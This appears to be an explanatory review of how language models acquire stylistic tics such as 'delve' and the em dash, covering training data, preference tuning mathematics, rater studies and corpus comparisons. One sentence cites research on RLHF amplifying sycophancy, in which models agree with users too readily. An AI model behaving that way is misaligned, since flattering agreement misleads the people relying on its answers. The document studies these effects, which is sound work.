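# Where the stylistic tics of language models come from, and whether they can identify AI-written text

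## How a language model acquires a style, and what counts as a human origin

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, run on such models. Many readers treat certain habits in chatbot prose as signs of machine authorship, such as the em dash, the word "delve", the construction "it's not X, it's Y", the opening that promises a list, and the grouping of items in threes. People wrote all of these long before chatbots existed, but human writing only partly explains where the habits come from. A model goes through several stages of training, different people and programs supply the text at each stage, and a form that was rare in human writing can be common in the model's output by the end.

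Such a habit is usually called a tic. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the research and of public complaints, defines a verbal tic as "a recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". A pattern is recurrent if an observer has seen it repeatedly across comparable contexts, or many times in one long conversation. The weak tie to need excludes repetition that serves a purpose, since a manual has to repeat its technical terms and a reassuring phrase may suit someone who has just described a bereavement. The review's categories include favourite words, stock openings, formulaic contrasts, routine praise, canned empathy, repetition and padding.

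Wu and colleagues therefore propose measuring both the share of responses that contain the pattern and the share in which an annotator judges at least one occurrence unnecessary or inappropriate. Software can count the first, but a string search can't make the judgment that the second requires.

### Whose text enters at each stage

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Commercial developers disclose little about their corpora, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which can therefore serve as an example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, and small amounts of mathematics and encyclopedia text.

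People wrote most of that, but chatbots had already influenced it. The web crawls run to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so they almost certainly include some machine-written pages. The developers also scored every web page with a quality classifier and repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. For examples of good text, they gave the classifier several collections of questions and answers, including WildChat, a log of real conversations with ChatGPT. They modeled the classifier on an earlier filter, which *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes as selecting text that resembles a reference corpus of mostly GPT-4 conversations. A page that a person wrote in 2009 can therefore appear more often in the corpus because it resembles a chatbot's answers.

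Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens. About 58% of this mix comes from sources that the developers label synthetic, including reasoning traces from other companies' models. The result still counts as a base model, meaning one that has not been tuned as an assistant. This makes it harder to use a base model as a stand-in for human habits, since a tic already present there may have come from another model.

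The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example answers. Developers can pay people to write these answers, but for Olmo 3, other models wrote much of the material. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1, and for the reasoning version they generated answers with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. About 300,000 of the 2.15 million prompts for the non-reasoning version were users' questions from WildChat. If GPT-4.1 uses a certain phrase often, that phrase can appear in the answers the new model is trained to imitate.

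Preference tuning comes last and trains the model on human judgements of its answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the SFT model produces two answers to a prompt and a person chooses the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The paper introduces direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

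The feedback used to train a language model does not have to come from humans. For many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. For other pairs, a GPT model judged the answers. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen3 32B scored open-ended chat answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

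Answer length is one example of how this can affect style. Large models write longer answers than small ones, and model judges tend to favour length, so the preferred answers were longer. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the gap was at least 538 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that models learn this bias along with the intended lesson, so they capped the gap at 100 tokens for chat data. They set no comparable limit on phrasing or punctuation. Any other habit that Qwen3 32B shows more often than the smaller Qwen3 model would be reinforced in the same way, whether or not readers like it.

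### Three questions in one

Asking whether a model's stylistic habit came from human writing combines three questions: whether the form existed in human text, whether people used it at the model's rate in comparable writing, and what selected it over everything else the model could have written. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), a study of the em dash, makes a related distinction between why a habit was available for selection and the fact that tuning selected it.

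It is easiest to check whether a phrase exists in the training data at all. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds stretches of model output that appear verbatim in that data. In one example, a phrase from a model's Tolkien-style story also appears in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. A match proves that the phrase was in the training data for the model to learn, but not how often people used it. It doesn't even prove that a person wrote the phrase, because the tool also searches the tuning data, much of which is machine-written.

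A tic from fiction shows how much the three answers can differ. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for 20,000 stories, using plain requests such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. Eleven such words, mostly names and old-fashioned occupations, were enough to catch 88.3% of the stories.

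Elias certainly existed in human writing. In a corpus of 2,700 contemporary novels the name occurs 2.7 times per million words. In the generated stories it occurs 2,428 times per million, about 900 times as often, and since both sides of that comparison are fiction, a difference of genre cannot explain much of it. (Novels are a loose match for very short stories, but Hamilton and Mimno found similarly low rates in amateur stories from a Reddit forum.)

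The frequency of the name Elias is harder to explain. Hamilton and Mimno could search the training data of one of the four models, an Olmo 3. The name was about as rare in the fiction in its pretraining corpus as in novels. In the stories used for tuning, it reached 52.7 per million, well above the human rate but only a fiftieth of the rate in the output. The share of tuning stories containing any of the eleven words rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, which points towards the later stages. But the DPO figure covers only the accepted answers, and detecting a preference for lighthouses would require comparing them with the rejected ones. Hamilton and Mimno leave the cause open but guess that tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material and towards whatever is safest. The model may also have inherited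 the habit from other models, which wrote many of the tuning stories.

### The amplification ratio and its main distortion

The amplification ratio is a feature's rate in model output divided by its rate in a human reference corpus. A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the feature as often as the people in the corpus do. The name "Elias" has a ratio of about 900 when the reference corpus is novels.

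The trouble lies in the choice of corpus. Suppose that all the documents in a corpus are equally long, that 5% of them are explainers with 20 bullet points per 1,000 words, and that the other 95% average 0.2. The corpus as a whole then has

$$0.05 \times 20 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 1.19$$

bullets per 1,000 words. Now take a model that writes only explainers, because its users ask for nothing else, and that uses bullets in them exactly as people do. Its amplification ratio is 20/1.19, or about 17. Anyone who saw only that figure would conclude that training had multiplied the bullets seventeenfold, when within the genre there is no difference between the model and the people at all.

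This is the effect of context shift, the difference between the mix of genres in a corpus and the narrower mix that users ask a model to write. The ratio splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{model}}{\text{whole corpus}} = \frac{\text{model}}{\text{people, same genre}} \times \frac{\text{people, same genre}}{\text{whole corpus}}$$

If the model in the example used 30 bullets per 1,000 words, its ratio against the whole corpus would be about 25. Context shift would account for a factor of 17, and the model's own habit for a factor of only 1.5. The distortion can also go the other way, so that a feature people use mainly in novels looks suppressed in a model that mostly answers questions about spreadsheets.

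Real corpora are at least as mixed as the invented one. Wettig and colleagues sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, including tutorials, listicles, FAQs, product pages, legal notices, user reviews and spam. A chatbot rarely writes a privacy policy or a page of search results, yet such pages lower the average for bullets, headings and second-person address. Decisions about the data also change the mix. Wettig and colleagues found that quality filters alter the proportions of formats, and that tuning the mixture to do well on one common benchmark greatly increased the share of tutorials. "The rate in the training data" can therefore mean the rate in the raw crawl, the filtered corpus or the final mix, and these three rates differ.

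Matching by format helps, but only up to a point, since "tutorial" in this scheme covers cooking recipes as well as online maths courses. Even within a narrow genre people differ a great deal. The eight published essays that Freeburg used as a human baseline ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words. A model that produced 10 would have a ratio of 30 against the most sparing essay and 0.6 against the most lavish. (Against the weighted mean of the eight, 3.23, it would have a ratio of about 3.)

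Length also distorts the comparison. Wu and colleagues point out that longer responses give any pattern more chances to appear. Suppose models and people both use a phrase at random, on average once per 1,000 words. About 10% of 100-word answers will contain it, and about 63% of 1,000-word answers. A model that writes long answers can then seem six times as prone to the phrase as a person who writes short ones, although both use it at the same rate per word.

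### How tuning magnifies a mild preference

A ratio that stays high after matching for genre and length needs an explanation, and preference tuning offers one that requires no strong taste on anybody's part. The mathematics is short. Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

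$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

An answer with a feature that adds 0.2 to its reward wins 55% of comparisons with an otherwise equal answer, which is a mild preference.

Tuning then looks for the model $\pi$ that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For any prompt $x$, the best possible solution has a simple form:

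$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The starting model here is the SFT model, so it already includes whatever SFT added.

Because $\beta$ is usually well below 1, dividing by it enlarges small rewards. *GAW-PO* (2026), for instance, reports tuning an SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 (a copy of the model saved at one stage of training) with $\beta = 0.1$. A bonus of 0.2 corresponds to the answer with the feature being preferred in 55 comparisons out of 100. Dividing that bonus by 0.1 gives an exponent of 2, so the odds of the feature rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. If 5% of the starting model's answers had the feature, the odds would go from 0.053 to 0.389, and about 28% of the tuned model's answers would have it,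 more than five times the original share.

The outcome depends heavily on $\beta$ and on where the feature starts, as the following shares of answers show, all for the same bonus of 0.2:

| Share before tuning | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 5% | 6% | 28% | 74% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |

The last column also applies to a model tuned twice at $\beta = 0.1$, if drift in the second round is measured from the result of the first. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that resetting the reference model in this way $k$ times acts like dividing $\beta$ by $k$.

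The formula only multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Selection can therefore favour only answers that the model could already produce. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which concerns models that agree with users too readily, derives the general result that the change in a behaviour's frequency scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its frequency in the starting model. Behaviours that are nearly absent or nearly universal change little in absolute terms, and those in between change most.

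There is some evidence of small bonuses for style. According to earlier research summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. In the formula, a reward for being typical raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than one. If that power is 2, a phrasing that starts at 60%, with its only alternative at 40%, rises to 69%. According to the same paper, narrowing is not inevitable, and some models turn out more varied than the human text they are meant to match.

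Reward models may add their own distortion. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly certain surface features correlate with human preferences and with reward model scores, and suggests that a reward model may turn a weak correlation in its training data into a much stronger preference.

The rise from 5% to 28% assumes that answers with and without the feature earn the same rewards, apart from the bonus for the feature itself. If the feature is more common in better answers, as lists might be in thorough ones, it will spread even without a bonus. The calculation also assumes that the 5% rate holds for each prompt. If the feature appears in half the answers to one prompt in ten and in no others, the average is still 5%, but tuning raises it only to about 9%.

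The formula also requires training to come close to the optimum, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms only approximate the objective behind it. Some developers drop part of that objective. Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage to allow larger changes, and report that this did not destabilise training. Without the penalty, the formula cannot predict the size of the effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the model gives only the highest-scoring of the answers it could already produce. How close a real model gets to that limit depends on how long its developers keep training.

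## "Delve" and other overused words

In theory, a mild preference among raters can multiply a word's frequency. Most of the research on whether this happened to "delve" uses scientific abstracts, because free archives hold millions of them from before and after ChatGPT.

### Twenty-one unexplained words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed for words that became more frequent between 2020 and 2024. About 7,300 had risen significantly. Many of these, such as "omicron", had risen for obvious reasons. They therefore worked down from the largest percentage increases, removing every word whose rise a scientific advance or world event could explain, until they had kept 50.

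An unexplained rise in a word's use may not come from chatbots. "Mash" increased tenfold, though ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it. Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and then write a new abstract from each summary. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in the machine-written abstracts than in the originals, and Juzek and Ward called these 21 the focal words. In PubMed, "delves" had gone from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words, and "underscores" from 4.50 to 45.19. Almost all of the focal words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared.

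### What the first tests could rule out

Juzek and Ward listed the possible causes: the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, the model's architecture, the algorithms, the request for scientific prose, human feedback, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data or said who its raters are, so every test had to be indirect.

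To test whether the pretraining text was the source, Juzek and Ward looked up the focal words in PubMed, preprint abstracts, news text and Wikipedia. The words were far more frequent in ChatGPT's output than in any of these collections. Two of the four consist of abstracts, so context shift can't explain the gap. ChatGPT was therefore probably not just reproducing the words' frequency in its pretraining data. Juzek and Ward suspect that the data still had some influence, and the test can't rule this out because the four collections only approximate a corpus that nobody outside OpenAI has seen.

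To test whether architecture or algorithms were the cause, the paper compared the base and chat-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 on per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. The base model scored almost the same on human abstracts (1.616) as on ChatGPT's (1.633). The chat model scored 1.051 on human abstracts and 0.886 on ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to it. The two models share an architecture, so architecture alone can't explain the difference between them, which leaves the tuning. But the test doesn't separate fine-tuning from RLHF, and entropy reflects the whole text, of which the 21 overused words are a small part.

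Juzek and Ward did not test temperature or the request for scientific prose separately. In later work, researchers at the same university turned off random sampling for both base and tuned models, and the tuned models still overused many words that the base models did not. The overuse can therefore occur without the randomness that temperature controls.

### Readers who disliked "delve"

If human feedback is responsible, people should prefer texts that contain the focal words. Juzek and Ward recruited 201 participants in India and showed them pairs of abstracts about the same paper. ChatGPT-3.5 had written both, one with at least three focal words and the other with none. After exclusions, 607 ratings of such pairs remained.

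Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without focal words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). In half of the pairs, the version with focal words had "delve" in its first sentence. For those pairs the preference was significant, with about 58% choosing the abstract without focal words, by the statistical model's estimate. For the remaining pairs the estimate was about 48%, not significantly different from an even split.

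Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT. That is plausible for a young, online group, but Juzek and Ward had originally planned to analyse all the pairs together, and splitting them left few ratings in each set. ChatGPT also had to include certain words in the abstracts whether or not they suited the paper, and an abstract that uses "surpasses" where it doesn't fit is likely to be worse for that reason alone.

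### The 2025 follow-up

The second study, Juzek and Ward's *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), avoided that flaw by drawing its words from text the models generated. It first looked for words that tuning had made more frequent. It had base and tuned versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, which produced more than 2 million words from each model. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 occurrences per million words in the base model's output to 124.9 in the tuned model's, "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4.

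The exact multiples are unreliable for the rarest words, since 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in a corpus of that size. The list also includes "radar", because a few abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model kept writing about it. Still, the list contains 28 of 32 words that earlier studies had described as overused, and 813 of its 814 words were also more frequent in the tuned model's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

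Juzek and Ward then imitated how developers collect preferences. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had the tuned Llama write 500 versions of each from the keywords alone. They kept versions of 90 to 110 words and, to avoid another backlash, discarded any that contained one of the 21 focal words from the first study, including "delve". They scored each remaining version by adding up its words' percentage increases from base to tuned model and dividing by 1,000. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of about the same length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

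They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is an official language or widely used, 90% in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. This sample was meant to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire. Each participant judged 20 pairs. They excluded 46.8% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the high-scoring version over the low-scoring one 52.4% of the time.

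A chi-square test puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 1%. But that test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person gave up to 20 and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, with a test statistic of 33.2, but that statistic compares the share with zero, and the relevant comparison is with 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the share is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split. By that calculation, the preference may be real, but the study doesn't firmly establish it.

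Even a real preference of this size would not explain the observed increases on its own. Under the Bradley–Terry model, winning 52.4% of comparisons corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.096. With $\beta = 0.1$, tuning to the optimum multiplies the odds of the favoured version by $e^{0.96}$, or about 2.6, whereas "underscore" became 29 times as frequent. The bonus is also spread over a whole group of words, so each word accounts for only part of it. To produce the observed increases, tuning would need a smaller $\beta$, several rounds, stronger preferences among the real raters, or a contribution from the fine-tuning examples.

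Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out to participants, as "delve" had. If so, Meta's raters may have liked it before it became conspicuous, but a later experiment can't confirm that.

### Measuring overuse without hand-picked words

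Both studies relied on the researchers' judgment at some point, if only to decide which words looked plausible. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) replaces that judgment with two scores that a computer can calculate for every word. The researchers split 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021 near the middle and had the base and tuned versions of six model families write the second half of each. They compared the models' text with the original second halves, so the human and model text had the same genre and topic.

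To keep repetitive or long texts from distorting the counts, the method takes a window of 50 tokens from the same relative position in the human, base and tuned continuations and records only whether the word occurs there. If it occurs in $c_S(w)$ of $R$ windows from source $S$, its estimated prevalence is

$$\ell_S(w) = \frac{c_S(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}}{R + 1}$$

where the added constants keep the estimate for a very rare word from being exactly zero. The Lexical Alignment Score (LAS) of a word is its prevalence in a model's text minus its prevalence in the human text:

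$$\mathrm{LAS}(w) = \ell_{\text{model}}(w) - \ell_{\text{human}}(w)$$

A word found in 18% of a model's windows and 10% of human windows has a score of 0.08. A negative score indicates underuse.

The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) is meant to isolate the part of the overuse that appears after the base stage. With $H$, $B$ and $I$ for the word's prevalence in human, base and tuned text, it is

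$$\mathrm{TPS}(w) = \min(I - H,\; I - B) - \max(0,\; B - H)$$

Suppose a word occurs in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of tuned windows. The smaller of the two differences is 0.08, the base model's own excess is 0.02, and the score is 0.06. An excess in the base model lowers the score twice. If the three figures were 10%, 15% and 20%, the score would be zero, even though tuning had raised the word's prevalence by a third. A high TPS is therefore good evidence that a word's overuse began after pretraining, but a low one doesn't prove that tuning had no effect.

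Averaged over the six tuned models, the most overused content words include "suggest" (LAS 0.093), "finding" (0.080), "furthermore" (0.077), "additionally" (0.074) and "highlight" (0.059). Grammatical words such as "these" (0.162) and "to" (0.123) have some of the highest scores, though readers rarely complain about them.

The two scores together show that these words became overused at different stages of training. "Furthermore" has a TPS of 0.075 and "highlight" one of 0.057, so nearly all of their overuse appeared after the base stage. The base models already overused "suggest", with an average LAS of 0.096, slightly above the figure for the tuned models, so tuning did not create this overuse. The study always took the model's most likely next token, which may favour stock scientific phrases such as "these results suggest that".

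A text's score is the square root of the average squared word score across all its tokens. The table gives LAS for another 8,400 abstracts that Juzek and colleagues scored as a check. The TPS ratios come from *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026), a companion paper on the same model families. A ratio above 1 means that the tuned model's text has a higher TPS than the base model's. The LAS of human text is 0.0304, since people also use words that models overuse or underuse.

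| Model family | LAS, base | LAS, tuned | TPS ratio, tuned to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 0.0346 | 0.0306 | 1.73 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.0332 | 0.0326 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.0331 | 0.0338 | 1.19 |
| Mistral | 0.0333 | 0.0320 | above 1 |
| Olmo 2 | 0.0345 | 0.0317 | 1.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.0329 | 0.0304 | above 1 |

In five of the six families, tuning brought the overall choice of words closer to human usage. When Juzek and colleagues counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the improvement shrank in two families and reversed in four. The words readers complain about, such as "crucial" and "enhance", belong to this group, where tuning helps least or does harm.

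Despite its name, the second "preference" score can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning, as Ming and colleagues acknowledge. A model could have picked up "furthermore" from its example answers before preference tuning began. All six models are also fairly small, and ChatGPT is not among them because OpenAI has released no base version of its models since GPT-4.

"Delve" does not appear among the top words because LAS is a difference, which favours words that are already common. A word that rises from 0.01% of windows to 0.5% becomes 50 times as frequent but scores only 0.0049, less than a tenth of the score for "highlight". Juzek and colleagues suggest using ratios for such words. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) does this with the logarithm of the ratio of model prevalence to human prevalence, and requires at least 20 occurrences in the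 model's text so that a few chance occurrences can't put a word at the top.

### Did "delve" come from African raters?

A popular explanation traces "delve" to the English of the people who rated the models' answers. On 7 April 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that the word in a cold email was a sign of ChatGPT. Many Nigerians objected because they used the word themselves, the news site TheCable reported. The two earliest versions of the explanation quoted in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) date from 16 April. In the Guardian, Alex Hern wrote that "delve" was much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the US, and that the workers training ChatGPT had passed it on, producing "an AI system that writes slightly like an African". Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, made a similar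 suggestion on LinkedIn.

Hern describes the workers as supplying example text, which would place the effect in SFT. Willison's summary, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (2024), refers to RLHF, where the workers would only compare answers. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) quotes a third explanation, in which the model picked up Nigerian usage from its internet training text rather than from raters.

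The rater hypothesis holds only if West or East Africans wrote or ranked a substantial share of ChatGPT's training answers, their English uses "delve" unusually often, and this habit influenced what they wrote or chose. Tuning must then have magnified that preference, a step that is well understood in theory. The evidence for the other steps is uneven.

Africans' data work for AI companies is well documented. ITWeb names Kenya, Uganda, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa, and platforms including Sama and Remotasks. But the tasks it describes are labelling images and filtering toxic content, which would not teach a model what good prose sounds like. The best-known case involving OpenAI, which Time magazine investigated in 2023, also concerned Kenyan workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. Juzek and Ward found little public information about who ranked the answers. Experts quoted in AI Now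 Institute's *America already has an AI underclass* accuse companies of deliberately playing down the role of human feedback, and some of this work takes place in the US, as the title indicates. It is therefore an assumption, though not an unreasonable one, that large numbers of Nigerians or Kenyans ranked ChatGPT's answers.

The corpus evidence on "delve" is thin and points in different directions:

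- Juzek and Ward (2024) checked the focal words in the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most national varieties, and found no variety especially rich in them.
- Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, counted 5 hits for "delve" in about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and 22 in 7 million words of American English. The Nigerian rate is four times as high, but with five hits, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 4 and 29 per million, against 3 in the American sample.
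- Ugwuanyi looked up "delve into" in a corpus of online news. The phrase was most frequent in Asian varieties, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top.

None of these corpora settles Hern's claim, which was about business English. Ugwuanyi's news ranking also doesn't separate the years before ChatGPT from those after it. The phrase became almost three times as frequent in 2023, so some countries may rank high because their journalists started using chatbots early. There is even less evidence for East Africa. A corpus of Kenyan and Tanzanian English exists, but neither Chooi nor Ugwuanyi reports a figure for "delve" in Kenya.

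Chooi also attempted the most direct test of the whole chain. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, cut off its workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Meta had released Llama 2 eight months before and released Llama 3.1 four months after. If Nigerian raters had influenced Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, tuning should have moved only Llama 2 towards Nigerian English. Chooi compared the frequencies of word pairs in the models' output with those in Nigerian and American corpora, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones.

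| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The difference grew for Llama 2 and shrank for Llama 3.1, as the hypothesis predicts. But tuning moved both models away from both Nigerian and American English, and Llama 2 simply moved further from American English. The tuned Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", which Chooi connects with the formal register that Nigerian schools teach. The effect is small and could have other causes, since the Nigerian and American corpora differ in genre and the two Llamas had different fine-tuning data. Chooi also infers, without direct evidence, that Meta used Scale AI's Nigerian workers.

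The counts for "delve" itself fit the hypothesis poorly. The tuned Llama 3.1, supposedly trained without Nigerian raters, used the word 12 times in about 244,000 word pairs, while the tuned Llama 2 used it 7 times in about 224,000. Chooi considers the counts too small for any conclusion about the word. The two base models used it only three times between them, which is slight evidence against the internet-text version of the hypothesis, because a habit learned in pretraining should already appear in base models.

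There is also no evidence that raters of any nationality preferred "delve". Only the first of the two experiments included the word, and its participants, all in India, preferred the abstracts without it. The second had mostly African participants but no comparison group from elsewhere, so it can't show that dialect influenced their choices. Instructions to data workers may also suppress dialect. Ugwuanyi cites interviews in which workers from six countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, described strict quality rules based on Western norms that left little room for their own English.

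### Why raters may favour words that readers dislike

Time pressure could explain the preference without any difference of dialect. Juzek and Ward point out that companies often underpay and rush the people who rate answers. Someone who has to choose between two long texts on an unfamiliar subject may take "intricate" or "underscores" as a sign of competence, because checking the content takes longer. Juzek and Ward suspect that raters saw few scientific abstracts, and that a preference formed on academic prose in general carried over to them.

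The words that tuning favours fit this account. Ming and colleagues sorted the content words by origin and found that tuned models generally shifted towards words from French and Latin, such as "enhance" and "nuanced", and away from Germanic ones. Words from French and Latin have marked formality and status in English since French was the language of the ruling class. Llama is a partial exception. Its nouns and adverbs shifted in the same direction, but it used fewer of both, and its overall share of French and Latin words fell. Ming and colleagues offer prestige only as a possible interpretation, and their categories are coarse.

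Raters' age may also contribute. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so Juzek and Ward (2025) suggest that the models may have sped up an ordinary change between generations. If so, readers who dislike the words are reacting partly as older speakers often do to younger speakers' language. No experiment has yet compared age groups, dialects and working conditions, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

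A rater also compares only two answers at a time, so one "delve" in the better-sounding answer does no harm, and the rater can't see that the word will turn up in thousands of others. A regular user sees many of those answers and begins to notice the word. Once people associate it with chatbots, it no longer suggests care or learning, and a later rater may mark down an answer that uses it. The reactions to "delve" and "nuanced" in the two experiments are consistent with this reversal, though participants in neither experiment were asked whether they recognised the words.

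## The em dash

The em dash (—) is a horizontal line about as wide as a capital M. Writers use it to set off an aside, to replace a colon or semicolon, or to show that a speaker has broken off. Em dashes were already common in published prose before ChatGPT, unlike "delve", which was so rare that regular use of it stood out. The puzzle is therefore why some models use so many em dashes while others use none.

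### Dashes in human writing

English printers were using long dashes by 1623. Oikofuge's blog post *Em Dash* gives an example from Shakespeare's First Folio in which King Lear interrupts himself. By 1733 Jonathan Swift was mocking modern verse for its "num'rous Breaks" and dashes.

According to a study of punctuation in English corpora, quoted in Goedecke's *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, dash use rose after 1750 and peaked around 1860 at about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words. It then fell until the 1950s and has since fluctuated between 2.5 and 2.75 per 1,000. The 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Em Dash* gives counts for three novels from the decades before the peak.

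In recent writing, the rate of em dashes depends heavily on genre. Danjou, in *The Em Dash Is Dead*, counted 77 in the 68,000 words of a programming book he wrote about ten years earlier. Brewster (2026), in *AI-Generated Substacks?*, found about one per 1,000 words in top Substack newsletters before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* gives an even lower rate for ordinary web pages in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The rate is much higher in Freeburg's human baseline, which consists of eight essays of literary criticism, journalism and technical writing totaling 57,232 words.

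| Human writing | Dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| *Jane Eyre* | 11.1 |
| *Moby-Dick* | 7.8 |
| *Oliver Twist* | 4.5 |
| English corpora, around 1860 | 3.5 |
| English corpora, since the 1950s | 2.5 to 2.75 |
| Freeburg's eight essays | 3.23 (range 0.33 to 17.12) |
| Danjou's programming book | 1.1 |
| Top Substack newsletters before ChatGPT | about 1 |
| Web pages, early 2023 | 0.58 |

The average fell by only about a quarter after 1860. Differences between writers are far larger. *Jane Eyre* has two and a half times as many dashes per word as *Oliver Twist*, and the rate in Freeburg's essays varies by a factor of about 50. The figures are only roughly comparable, because some counts leave out the shorter en dash with spaces around it, which many British publishers prefer, and the double hyphen that people type when they can't find the dash.

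### How many dashes models use

Freeburg asked twelve tuned models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set of essays with no further instructions. For a second set, Freeburg told it to write only flowing prose, without markdown, headings, bullet points, bold text or lists. (Markdown marks formatting with plain-text symbols, such as asterisks around bold words.) Each set came to about 10,000 words, except those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write on only three topics because of a usage limit.

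| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Em dashes when told to avoid markdown | Markdown features per 1,000 words, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
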